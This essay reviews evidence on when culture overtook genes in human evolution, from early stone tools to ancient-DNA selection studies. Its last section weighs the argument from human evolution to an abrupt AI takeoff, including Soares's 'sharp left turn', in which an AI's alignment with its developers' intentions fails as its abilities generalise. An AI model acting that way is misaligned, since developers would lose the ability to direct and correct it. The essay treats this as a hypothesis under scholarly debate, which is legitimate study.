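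Supporters of early copying also have experimental evidence. In a 2015 experiment by Thomas Morgan and colleagues, described in Paige's thesis, modern people struggled to make simple flakes efficiently without someone to learn from and did better when taught with gestures and speech. This doesn't show that early hominins needed teaching, because a clumsy toolmaker who wastes stone still ends up with sharp edges. Others argue that toolmaking was so risky and laborious that natural selection must have favoured better copying. Tennie, Snyder and Planer reviewed the evidence on injuries and on the time, energy and stone that early toolmaking required, and found it too weak to support that conclusion.

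Hominins made handaxes with the same basic features for roughly 1.5 million years. Archaeologists usually attribute this stability to faithful copying, but copying errors should have changed the design over that time unless something corrected them. Corbey and colleagues (2016), in *The Acheulean handaxe*, suggested that the design was at least partly under genetic control, and compared it to a bird's song. If they are right, genetic evolution was partly responsible for improvements to the handaxe, and culture overtook it later than we would infer from the tools alone.

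Boyd thinks early technologies may have arisen, lasted for a while and disappeared, in what he described to Walker as "little bubbles of technology." The models of lost skills would predict this pattern when learners make many errors. Many sites with australopithecine fossils have no tools or cut-marked bones. But from about two million years ago, archaeologists never find the fossils of early *Homo* without stone tools.

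Key and Williams (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, tested whether the African record has gaps long enough to suggest that hominins forgot how to make stone tools. The four longest gaps between dated sites of the Oldowan, the first widespread stone industry, mostly simple cores and flakes, last about 90,000, 125,000, 170,000 and 180,000 years. For each gap, Key and Williams calculated how surprising it would be if the same process had produced the sites on either side. None was surprising enough to indicate that toolmaking had been lost, so they inferred a continuous record from 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago.

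The test is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A gap of 180,000 years is 7,200 generations at 25 years each, so toolmaking could have vanished for a thousand generations without leaving a detectable break. Key and Williams also acknowledge that repeated loss and reinvention would fit the dates. Their result is compatible with Boyd's bubbles if toolmaking died out in one valley while it continued in another. At Namorotukunan in Kenya, which archaeologists described in 2025, tools appear in three layers spread over about 300,000 years, despite large changes in climate. This is good evidence that toolmaking remained useful there, but it can't show that the skill was passed from teacher to pupil without a break.

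Another discovery from 2025 fits Boyd's account fairly well. In *Systematic bone tool production at 1.5 million years ago*, Ignacio de la Torre and colleagues described 27 shaped bone tools from Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. They are about a million years older than the next known bone tools of such regular design. Either the technique disappeared and was later reinvented, or the bone tools made in between have rotted away or gone unnoticed.

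If Tennie and colleagues are right, early tools hardly improved because each maker more or less started from scratch. If hominins were already copying one another, then copying existed for more than two million years without producing rapid improvement, and something else must have slowed cultural improvement.

### Was there a human revolution?

*Homo sapiens* had appeared by about 300,000 years ago, but plentiful art, ornaments and finely made bone tools are much younger. The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that people became fully modern in behaviour only about 50,000 years ago. Before then, in his view, people in Africa looked much like us but behaved much like Neanderthals. Afterwards, art, ornaments, new kinds of tool and better fishing appeared close together, and people spread across Eurasia. Klein proposed that this sudden cultural change resulted from a genetic change that reorganised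 the brain, perhaps making modern speech possible.

The change in the brain may not have altered the shape of the skull, so fossils can't confirm it. One candidate Klein considered was FOXP2, a gene that affects speech, but in 2007 geneticists found that Neanderthals had the same version of its protein as modern humans. The change would also have had to spread quickly. To go from one person in 10,000 to 99% of the population within 10,000 years, or 400 generations, a gene variant would have to give its carriers about 3.5% more surviving offspring. That is possible, but some human populations had already been largely separate for tens of thousands of years, so the variant would have had to reach all of them through later intermarriage.

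Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected the idea of a sudden change in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They found most of the supposedly new behaviours in Africa tens of thousands of years before Klein's date, beginning with blades and pigments more than 250,000 years ago. Long-distance exchange, bone tools and fishing followed at different times and places. In their view, people developed modern behaviour gradually in Africa and then took it elsewhere. The change looked sudden in Europe because *Homo sapiens* already had most of these behaviours when they arrived there. Klein replied that many of the early African finds were isolated or badly dated, and that evidence of modern behaviour became common only later.

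Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, report that Kelly, Mackie and Kandel tested whether better preservation alone explained the sharp rise in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago, and concluded that the rise was real. But people can start making far more beads because their population has grown, or because they meet strangers more often, without any change in their brains.

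Two discoveries reported in January 2026 make a threshold at 50,000 years ago harder to defend. Isaksson, Högberg and Lombard found plant poison on 60,000-year-old stone arrow tips from South Africa. Poison works slowly, so the hunters had to anticipate its effect and follow the animal until it came. Oktaviana and colleagues described a hand stencil at least 67,800 years old in a cave on an island off Sulawesi, in Indonesia. Neither discovery rules out a genetic change, but both would push it further back.

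Rob Davis and colleagues reported in December 2025, in *Earliest evidence of making fire*, that people at Barnham in Suffolk, England, made fire about 400,000 years ago. They found baked sediment, heat-shattered handaxes and pieces of pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck with flint. Until then, the oldest good evidence of deliberate fire-making was about 50,000 years old. One site moved the date back by about 350,000 years, which is a reason to distrust any account that depends on several techniques having first appeared together.

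Gradual assembly has problems as well. In *The revolution that still isn't* (2023), Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed the African evidence region by region. They found that innovations appeared at different times in different regions, lasted different lengths of time and often disappeared, with long periods of little change in between. There was neither a complete package at one date nor a steady build-up across the continent. Scerri and Will attribute this mainly to population size and contact between populations. They think it took many millennia before enough people were in contact for culture to accumulate reliably. The pattern resembles Boyd's bubbles on a larger scale, and their explanation accounts for both the early African finds and the later abundance better than either of the older accounts.

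The objects people leave behind are a poor measure of what they could do. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, examined the belongings of three present-day African forager groups. These people are as modern as anyone, but they would leave very little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour, perhaps because they own few things and move often. Liu and Stout (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, disputed some of these conclusions, but they agree that archaeologists should stop sorting past people into modern and premodern.

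Colagè and d'Errico avoided that division by asking how people would have had to teach 103 cultural traits of the Old Stone Age to pass them on. They judged how close the learner had to be to the expert, how often they had to meet, and who had to teach whom. They concluded that at least 600,000 years ago people could explain things openly to one another, perhaps by combining gesture and speech, and that the crucial period for modern language was between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. Their first date matches Paige and Perreault's, but both come from much the same archaeological record. They also admit that the judgements of difficulty are those of modern archaeologists.

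### The dates on one timeline

The table gives the length of each proposed step in years, in generations of 25 years, and as a share of the 3.3 million years since the earliest known stone tools. Some steps overlap. Klein's step is illustrative and allows 10,000 years for the change.

| Step | Approximate dates (years ago) | Length in years | Generations | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
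| Simple cores and flakes | 3.3 million to 1.8 million | 1.5 million | 60,000 | 45% |
| Handaxes and methods of up to 7 units | 1.8 million to 600,000 | 1.2 million | 48,000 | 36% |
| Methods of up to 18 units | 600,000 to the present | 600,000 | 24,000 | 18% |
| Gradual assembly of modern behaviour in Africa | 300,000 to 50,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Crucial period for modern language | 200,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 | 4,000 | 3% |
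| Klein's revolution | 50,000 to 40,000 | 10,000 | 400 | 0.3% |

The shares would be about half as large if measured from the split with chimpanzees, which Colagè and d'Errico date to five to seven million years ago.

On a chart of the whole record, complexity seems to rise suddenly after 600,000 years ago. The longest known method had gained about three units in the previous 1.2 million years, and it gained 11 in the next 600,000. But that was still only one extra unit every 55,000 years, or 2,200 generations. A genetic variant with a 1% advantage can spread in about 1,400 generations, so genes had time to respond to each new unit before the next one came.

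The proposed spread of modern language would have taken up only 3% of the time covered by the archaeological record, but that is still 4,000 generations, which is plenty of time for genetic evolution to have contributed. Only Klein's revolution would have been abrupt compared with the pace of genetic evolution, and it has the weakest evidence of any of the steps.

None of these steps was fast compared with how quickly people can pass on skills. If people teach a skill five years after learning it, even 10,000 years allows 2,000 rounds of teaching. A new technique could have spread across a continent in far less time. Yet toolmaking improved slowly for most of prehistory, probably because small, scattered groups kept losing what they had learned.

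Stone tools record only cultural change, but genes were changing too. Boyd told Walker that australopithecine brains stayed about the same size from 3.5 to 2 million years ago, then grew steeply in early *Homo*, to 1,000 or 1,100 cubic centimetres by a million years ago. Starting from the 450 that Paige gives for early hominins, that is about 60% of the way to the 1,400 of the first modern humans. Most of the growth in hominins' brains therefore happened while their stone tools barely changed, and the tools became much more complex only afterwards. Brain size is a crude measure of ability, but this order suggests that culture began to contribute more than genes at some point in the last million years.

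## What happened to genetic evolution after culture took the lead

Genetic evolution continued after culture became the main source of new human abilities. It may have sped up in the last 10,000 years, because farming and city life exposed people to new foods and diseases. By then, culture largely determined which genes natural selection favoured, but genes still limited what people could comfortably eat, how little they could sleep and how they gave birth.

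### Three stages

Waring and Wood argued in a 2021 review that culture is gradually replacing genes as humans' main system of inheritance. They developed the theory in a 2025 paper in *BioScience*. An earlier preprint with almost the same title divides the change into three stages.

In the first stage, natural selection builds the capacity for culture. People differ more in their inborn ability to learn than in what they have learned, because there isn't much to learn yet. Waring and Wood think this is the only stage in which genes really constrained culture. Their best evidence is the long period in which stone tools hardly changed, though small groups that kept losing skills would have left much the same record.

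In the second stage, genes and culture reinforce each other, as when brains and knowledge grew together. Waring and Wood suggest that culture also favoured long lives and menopause, since a woman can still teach after she stops bearing children. This is hard to test because she can also help feed her grandchildren, which could favour the same traits.

In the third stage, which Waring and Wood call cultural preemption, people solve a problem culturally before natural selection has had time to change their genes, and this weakens the selection. Glasses, for example, make poor eyesight much less of a handicap. Kevin Laland showed mathematically in 1992 that cultural change can slow genetic change in this way if it is fast enough.

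The stages overlap. *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation* (2020) raises the possibility that people moving into a new environment usually adapt culturally first and genetically much later. People who migrated to cold parts of Eurasia adapted culturally long before modern medicine, and their bodies still changed eventually. Culture can therefore delay or weaken a genetic response without preventing it.

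### A share of variation is not a share of the credit

To measure how far the change has gone, Waring and Wood propose an index:

$$T_P = \frac{\eta_C^2}{\eta_C^2 + \eta_G^2}$$

Here $\eta_C^2$ is the share of the variation in a trait that cultural differences explain, and $\eta_G^2$ is the share that genetic differences explain. If culture explains 30% of the variation in how long people can stay out in the cold and genes explain 10%, then $T_P = 30/40 = 0.75$. The index excludes the other 60%, which is due to things like age and illness. Waring and Wood expect the index to be near 0 in the first stage, to rise sharply in the second and to approach 1 in the third.

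The index can mislead because it measures differences between people. The invented figures below show how it changes as parkas spread through a population.

| Situation | Variation due to genes | Variation due to culture | $T_P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a parka | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the people have parkas | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Everyone has an equally good parka | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, everyone depends on a cultural invention to survive the winter, but the index is back at zero because everyone has it. The same problem arises when measuring the influence of genes. People have ten fingers because of their genes, but if accidents cause most missing fingers, genes explain very little of the variation in how many fingers people have.

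A new medical treatment can move the index in either direction. Waring, Wood and Xue point out in *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation* that medicine makes people's immunity genes matter less, while making their health depend more on the health system they belong to. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna had stressed the ways culture makes the members of a group more alike, and Waring and colleagues replied that specialisation also makes them differ. Because both happen, $T_P$ might fall even as culture becomes more important.

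The index is therefore a poor guide to when culture overtook genes, because it describes differences between people at one moment, not how much each process adds to progress. It would also be hard to calculate for many important traits. Waring and Wood concede that nobody may ever be able to separate the genetic and cultural shares of a trait like cooperativeness.

### Milk, cooking and childbirth

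Dairy farming is the best-documented case of culture changing the direction of genetic evolution. Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after weaning. Once people kept dairy animals, those who continued to make lactase could get more food from the same herd. Different mutations that keep lactase production going spread in different populations. Hawks writes in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that there has been no selection for this trait in cultures where dairy animals were unimportant to the diet. That pattern is good evidence that dairying caused the genetic change.

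Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found that selection for the European lactase variant was strong until about 100 generations (nearly 3,000 years) ago. It then weakened, and there is little or no sign of it today. People may have found other ways to use milk or other things to eat, but the DNA does not show why the advantage faded.

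The evidence on cooking is less direct. Waring and Wood list a shorter gut as a likely result, because cooked food needs less digestion. But guts do not fossilise, and archaeologists disagree about when cooking became common, so researchers cannot trace the two changes together as they can with milk. The evidence on starch is firmer. *Darwin in Mind* (2011) describes a finding by Perry and colleagues that people from populations with starchy diets have, on average, more copies of the gene for amylase, an enzyme in saliva that breaks down starch. People with more copies also make more of the enzyme.

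Caesarean sections, by contrast, weaken selection. When a baby was too large for its mother's pelvis, one or both of them often died, so natural selection acted against the genes responsible. Surgery now saves many of these mothers and babies. In their 2021 review, Waring and Wood say that this has relaxed selection marginally and made a daughter born by caesarean slightly more likely to need one herself. But a resemblance between mothers and daughters shows only that the problem is partly inherited. To show that it is becoming more common for genetic reasons, researchers would have to separate genetic change from changes in diet, mothers' ages and doctors' habits.

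Surgery can change the outcome of a birth in an hour, but its genetic effects take many generations to become noticeable, so any effect so far is likely to be small. Suppose a harmful variant makes up 5% of the copies of a gene, and each copy reduces its carrier's expected number of children by 1%. In four generations, or a century, natural selection would reduce the variant's frequency to about 4.8%. If surgery removed the disadvantage completely, the frequency would stay at 5%.

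### Did culture slow genetic change or speed it up?

Preemption suggests that genetic evolution should have slowed as culture improved. Many scientists thought humans had evolved very little in the last 10,000 years, as Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times*. Until recently, they had too little ancient DNA to check.

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years. For each of 9.7 million genetic variants, they tested whether the date when a person lived helped predict whether that person carried the variant, after accounting for how closely the people were related. They accounted for relatedness because migration can make a variant more common even if it isn't useful. Migrants also bring all their other genes, so their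 arrival shows up in the pattern of relatedness.

They found 479 places in the genome where selection had very probably favoured one variant over another, compared with at most 21 in any earlier study of this kind. The median strength of selection was 0.86%, enough in the equation they fitted to raise a variant from 5% to about 19% of gene copies in 10,000 years. Some variants changed in frequency much faster. One that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease, in which the immune system reacts to gluten, went from almost nothing to about 20% in 4,000 years, perhaps because it protected people against some infection.

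It is less clear that selection sped up. There are only a handful of places in the genome where one population has only one variant and another population has only the other. There should be far more if so many variants had been under steady selection for tens of thousands of years. Akbari and colleagues suggest that selection may have kept changing direction, or that it may have become stronger once people took up farming.

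Genetic evolution probably did accelerate, but the way it is measured probably also exaggerates the acceleration. A variant of the immune gene TYK2 rose from about 0% to 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3%, apparently because it makes people more vulnerable to tuberculosis. Its frequency moved 15 percentage points in total, but the net change was only 3. Reversals like this make recent genetic change look faster than ancient change, as they do with arrowheads and pottery. But Akbari and colleagues also found that selection on immune, heart and metabolic traits was significantly stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. This is better evidence of a real acceleration because it compares two periods using the same method.

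Hawks and several colleagues had already argued for an acceleration in 2007, using DNA from living people in Europe, Africa and East Asia. They found hundreds of variants that seemed to have spread in the last 40,000 years, a rate about ten times the long-term average. They gave two largely cultural reasons. People had created new environments, and the population had grown more than a hundredfold, which produced far more mutations, some of them useful. Population growth can explain only part of the new results, because at most a third of the signals in West Eurasia look like new mutations that natural selection has favoured ever since they arose. Most of the other variants were much older and presumably became useful, or harmful, when conditions changed.

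Colbran and colleagues studied 7,244 people from five regions. They found 24 clear signals of selection in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas and none in South Asia or Africa. These numbers mostly reflect how much ancient DNA is available. Even in Europe, their test would miss about half the variants with a 2% advantage. The timing is more informative, because it shows that genetic evolution did not speed up or slow down everywhere at once. While selection for lactase was fading in Europe, selection was strengthening in East Asia on a gene that affects how people process alcohol and on another that helps them make certain fats from a plant-heavy diet.

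Geneticists disagree about how much of the selection Akbari and colleagues reported is real. The team's raw test scores were far higher than chance should produce, so they set their threshold by checking how often high-scoring variants also affect traits in living people. Sasha Gusev told Zimmer that accepting the findings still required "a leap of faith". Graham Coop thought the evidence was weaker for the team's larger estimate of at least 3,800 cases of selection. They reached that figure by lowering the threshold until they expected half of 7,689 candidates to be false, then counting the other half. The 479 strongest cases are enough to show that genetic adaptation did not stop.

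Results for single variants are not enough to show how fast genes were improving people's abilities. Akbari and colleagues also tested combinations of many variants, and found that those associated today with higher scores on intelligence tests became more common, mostly more than 2,000 years ago. But variants associated with smoking also became rarer over 10,000 years, and Europeans have had tobacco for less than 500, so natural selection must have been acting on some other effect of these variants. The same may be true of the variants associated with test scores, many of which also affect traits related to diabetes. Iain Mathieson, who led the first large study of this kind in 2015, told Zimmer that he found these results less convincing than those for single variants.

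Even a tenfold acceleration would have left genetic evolution slower than cultural change. The coeliac variant, among the fastest-spreading in the study, took 4,000 years to reach a fifth of gene copies. In less time, people in Mesopotamia went from their first cities to an empire and then to Persian rule.

Steady natural selection in one direction is also only a small part of genetic change. Akbari and colleagues estimate that it caused 2% of the changes in how common genetic variants were, and that migration, chance and selection that kept reversing caused the rest. Culture affects these too, which is why *Not by Selection Alone* argues that theories of gene-culture coevolution should include migration and chance. When the Kuba kingdom formed in central Africa, for example, previously separate peoples mixed and had children together, which altered their descendants' genes without making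 any particular gene more useful.

### How far has the change gone?

Waring and Wood think humans recently entered the third stage but are far from completing the transition. They acknowledge in their preprint that genes still play an "overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits". Waring sounded bolder in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, asking whether people's genes or the country they live in matters more to how their lives turn out.

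These statements are compatible because they are based on comparisons between different people. Two neighbours with the same schools, food and hospitals may differ in height mainly because of their genes. But if one person lives in a rich country and another in a very poor one, their countries may affect how long they live far more than their genes do. Any estimate of how far culture has replaced genes therefore depends on which people we compare.

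Waring and Wood's most disputed claim is that the change in inheritance is also turning societies into "superorganisms", much as single cells once combined into animals and solitary insects into colonies. They point out that hospitals, schools and food supplies belong to groups, so people's survival depends increasingly on the group. Figures in Carmel's *Human societal development* (2023) seem to support this. The largest political unit grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion in 12,000 years. Hunter-gatherers had two to four distinct occupations, while a modern American list has more than 5,000. Since the first city-states, very few people have been able to survive entirely outside society.

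In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) accepts that people have become more dependent on one another but denies that this makes a society an organism. Natural selection builds complex organisms when they reproduce in large numbers and the offspring inherit their parents' traits. Societies rarely produce daughter societies and mostly grow instead, which Nejad Kourki, following the biologist Daniel McShea, compares to an aspen spreading across a hillside. The philosopher Kim Sterelny adds that each forager group lasted a long time and competed with only a few others, so selection between groups would have been slow. McShea admits that these judgements are impressionistic, because nobody has measured how often societies reproduce.

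Waring and Wood had replied to similar objections in 2021. They argued that groups can compete without anyone dying and that people can belong to several groups at once. These points explain how a good institution might spread, but not how a society could reproduce, so the critics are right about superorganisms. But their objection does not affect the claim about inheritance, because people could come to rely on culture for nearly everything without their societies becoming organisms.

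### The limits genes still set

Many of Waring and Wood's examples of preemption are remedies for problems that culture caused by changing faster than genes. Industrial dairies sell milk to people who cannot digest it, so other companies sell lactase pills. Electric light and long working days cut into the sleep people need, so people buy blackout blinds and sleeping drugs. Farms produce more calories than human appetites evolved to handle, so governments regulate food. Culture is still in the lead, but people now devote a great deal of cultural effort to dealing with limits that natural selection has not had time to change.

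Other limits are looser. Languages tend to acquire colour words in a similar order, usually black and white first, then red, then yellow or green, probably because of how human vision works. But Waring and Wood note that genes do not seem to limit how many colour words a language can have. They also suggest that early people could not easily pronounce "f" and "v" until softer food changed the human bite. This is weaker evidence of a genetic limit, since soft food can change how a child's jaws and teeth develop without any genetic change.

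People have only a few ways to choose their children's genes directly, such as testing embryos before implanting them. Gene editing could remove some limits instead of working around them, and Waring and Wood expect it to become more common as it gets cheaper. Even then, a person with an edited gene would have to grow up before passing it on.

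## The argument from human evolution to an abrupt AI takeoff

Some AI researchers think AI could go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within weeks or even hours. They often cite human evolution as a precedent. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Humans became vastly more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years, a short time in evolution.
2. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains.
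3. So some small changes to the design of a mind bring enormous gains in ability.
4. AI developers also search among possible designs for minds, and may come across a change of this kind.
5. AI could therefore become vastly more capable in a short time, with little warning from earlier systems.

Modern humans can do far more than chimpanzees, but researchers disagree about when the difference arose, what caused it and whether the same cause could operate in AI.

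### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research on the dangers of AI, made the argument in a 2008 blog debate with Robin Hanson. His post *Surprised by Brains* is a dialogue between two imaginary observers who have watched life on Earth from the beginning and just noticed the first talking hominids. Skeptic supposes that brains might improve things 50% faster than natural selection does, and so take the lead in another eight billion years. Believer expects them to be about a thousand times as fast. Skeptic replies that chimpanzees share 95% of the hominids' genome, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. Believer is sure that they won't be, but can only guess why. Learning may compound during childhood, or a mind that lacks one crucial part may achieve almost nothing.

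The next day, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggested that one improvement had led to another. Understanding other people's minds may have helped our ancestors understand their own, which made language possible. Language then led to politics, where quick wits were an advantage. Natural selection could have worked at a constant pace throughout and still produced what looks like a jump. Yudkowsky called this a guess and noted that humans are a sample of one.

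The same post compares self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. Its behaviour depended on $k$, the average number of further atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. If $k$ is below 1, the reaction levels off. With the 57th layer, $k$ reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes for as long as the physicists let it run.

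The mathematics is close to that of knowledge passing between generations. If something outside the reaction splits one new atom per round, the number splitting levels off at $1/(1-k)$, or about 1,667 when $k$ is 0.9994. At 1.0006, it grows without limit, so a tiny difference in design greatly changes the eventual result. But crossing the threshold is abrupt only if the cycle time is short or the process goes well past the threshold. At 1.0006, the reaction needs about 1,155 rounds to double, which took two minutes in Chicago because each round lasted about a tenth of a second. With human generations of 25 years, it would take nearly 29,000 years.

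Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a debate with Paul Christiano, published as *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains could later design nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky argued that since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, a few genetic changes must have given humans abilities in many fields at once. He inferred that a small change in the design of a mind can produce a "lump of capability".

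Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that a system with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He noted that chimpanzees have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. He expected the world economy to stay on trend until an AI abruptly ended it, without the four-year doubling that Christiano predicted.

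Yudkowsky treated the roughly 10,000 years in which people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI systems as equivalent to a month of AI development, or possibly an hour. This conversion depends heavily on where the count starts. Ten thousand years is 1/330 of the time since the first known stone tools, so it corresponds to a month if AI takes about 27 years to develop. Under the same assumption, it corresponds to about four hours if we count from the first animals, some 600 million years ago. The human case gives no reason to prefer one starting point to the other.

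### Soares and the sharp left turn

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, predicted a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expected that at some point one team's AI would start to work well far outside the situations it was trained on, and would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks the AI's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intended, will fail at the same time. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection gave people appetites that led them to have children, but people later understood enough to invent condoms.

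The prediction about alignment is separate from the prediction of a jump in ability. Soares's main evidence for the jump is that humans "sharply kinked" the curves for measures such as airspeed, altitude and the weight of cargo an animal can carry. Humans did this without redesigning their own brains, so Soares thinks an AI could make a similar leap without improving itself.

Airspeed is a poor example for this purpose. For more than 99.9% of its existence, *Homo sapiens* could not fly. Aircraft depended on mathematics, metalworking and engines that people had developed over many generations, long after their brains reached their modern size. The kink is real, but it is direct evidence of the effects of accumulated culture and only indirect evidence of the effects of a new kind of brain.

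### How small was the change, and how sudden was the gain?

The 95% figure makes the change in the brain sound smaller than it was. Similarity between genomes doesn't measure similarity between abilities, since a small change in one gene can matter more than thousands of changes elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains also roughly tripled in size. If the two lineages split six million years ago, ours has had about 240,000 generations to change. A gene variant with a 1% advantage takes about 1,400 generations to spread, so about 170 such variants could have spread one after another, and many more if they spread at the same time. The differences may be few compared with all it takes to build a primate brain, but they need not have been one or two lucky changes. Yudkowsky's cascade fits this history better than a single missing part does.

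The gain in ability also came late. Most of the growth in hominin brains happened while stone tools barely changed, and farming and writing came only within the last 12,000 years or so. A commenter on *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* therefore proposed farming as a better candidate for the sharp turn, and pointed out that people in six places took it up independently. A new gene that had just appeared in one of those places can't explain all six cases.

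Yudkowsky has a reasonable answer to part of this. He accepts that people added new ways of thinking without further changes to their brains, and that this could happen very fast by evolutionary standards. His argument requires an earlier threshold, at which brains became general enough for all the later progress. The evidence is compatible with such a threshold, but it doesn't show that ability rose sharply when brains crossed it.

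### Hanson on sharing what people learn

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued that humans' dominance over chimpanzees was a sign that powerful insights into how to build a mind remain undiscovered. Hanson replied, in his summary *Debating Yudkowsky*, that humans' main advantage was their ability to accumulate insights through culture. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wide ranges gave people more use for it. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough traits like these to support it, so a modest difference between two species could eventually produce an enormous one.

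Yudkowsky had also pointed out that chimpanzees can't work as scientists. Hanson answered that they can't do simple jobs in human society either, although they seem intelligent enough for some of them. He explained this by noting that people have managed to domesticate few animal species. He argued that science required enough people in contact with one another, but no change in the brain.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain, without a clearly different architecture. Evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates would influence his view. Such evidence would help distinguish Hanson's account from Yudkowsky's, whereas the size of the human lead is consistent with both.

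The models of cumulative culture support Hanson's view of the threshold, but AI progress could also be abrupt if AI systems crossed a similar threshold by becoming much better at building on one another's discoveries. Hanson's account is a stronger argument against another of Yudkowsky's predictions, that one AI project would leave all the others behind. In a 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, Hanson said that early humans had gained a decisive advantage over other species, but that later innovators usually had a smaller one because others could copy them or trade with them. For example, the first farmers' neighbours could learn to farm, while chimpanzees could not learn to talk.

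In the discussion of *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky replied that a person can't install an improved brain algorithm, even if AIs trade such improvements among themselves. This is a good reason to think humans might fall behind AIs as a group, as chimpanzees fell behind humans. It doesn't explain why one AI would get ahead of the rest, and Hanson asked why the others would not soon have the same innovations.

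A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compared the two men's incidental predictions about AI and judged that Hanson had probably done a little better. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a very fast takeoff.) The comparison is evidence of how well each man understood AI in general, but it can't settle why humans overtook chimpanzees.

### Christiano on what natural selection was selecting for

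Christiano offered a different explanation for the human jump in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argued that chimpanzee evolution was not "primarily selecting for making and using technology", doing science or building up culture, and that the tasks chimpanzees face have only a little in common with these. Some simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at culture, but there was little selection pressure for them.

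If a breeder selected dogs for speed for a hundred generations and then started selecting them for herding, their herding might improve very quickly, even if herding improves smoothly under steady selection. The jump would come from the change in what the breeder selects for. Christiano thinks that what natural selection favored changed in a similar way during human evolution. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If a general ability is very useful, they should build it as early as they can, in a weak and expensive form, and then improve it gradually.

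Boyd and Richerson's adaptive valley supports the first half of this argument well, because natural selection can't cross the valley by favoring traits for their future benefits. A developer, however, can fund work on an ability that won't be useful until next year.

Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. In his view, it shows only that AI development differs from evolution, and then assumes that a different process will be smooth. If natural selection found humans without aiming for general intelligence, then designs of that kind exist, and people looking for them could find them too. *Takeoff Speeds* also requires AI that is general enough to double the world economy in four years but does not lead to something far more powerful within that time, so an early, weak form of generality is not enough.

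*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, another reply from 2018, compares natural selection to a walker who always takes small steps. If such a walker suddenly gains a lot of height, the landscape must contain a cliff, and someone who looks for the steepest way up is even more likely to find it. The reply adds that developers select for proxies, such as scores on games and other narrow tasks, rather than for intelligence directly, so their systems may improve unevenly for the same reason that animals did.

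The point about proxies is good, but the cliff is doubtful. Brain size, at least, grew gradually. Even during their steep growth between two million and one million years ago, hominin brains gained on average little more than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. A commenter on the same post concluded more modestly that natural selection may have started to favour intelligence late, and then made continuous progress that was fast only on an evolutionary timescale.

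In discussing the debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano also argued that a new process takes over when it is about as fast as the old one, because if AI were already improving itself much faster than people could improve it, it would have taken over earlier. This is nearly true by definition if "faster" means contributing more to current progress, since the crossover is the point where the two contributions are equal. But the newer process's contribution may be growing very quickly at that point, or may have jumped from almost nothing because someone supplied a missing part. Christiano said he could imagine models in which AI went quickly from much slower than humans to much faster, and wanted Yudkowsky to provide one.

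### Ngo's two questions

Ngo thought Christiano's objection had received too little scrutiny, and reduced it to two questions:

- Could simple changes have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture?
- Will people continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems?

Christiano's objection holds only if the answer to both questions is yes. If no simple change would have helped chimpanzees, natural selection didn't miss anything, and useful culture may appear all at once. If developers also miss simple changes, selecting for usefulness won't keep progress smooth. Ngo put the chance of a yes at about 50% for the question about chimpanzees and 30% for the one about developers.

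He considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. The first, to which he gave a 40% probability, was that culture isn't very useful until a species has other advanced skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of learners lasts about 10 steps on average, and at 95% it lasts about 20. A small improvement in copying can therefore make culture much more valuable. One reader objected that some skills are far easier to copy than others. Each skill may have its own sharp threshold, but if the thresholds are spread out, the number of skills a species can keep will rise smoothly as copying improves.

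Ngo gave 45% to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that culture would have been useful but natural selection on individuals didn't favour it. Language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners can't always trust what they hear. But other kinds of cooperation overcame similar problems, perhaps by starting among relatives. Ngo gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are so complex that many other abilities had to evolve first.

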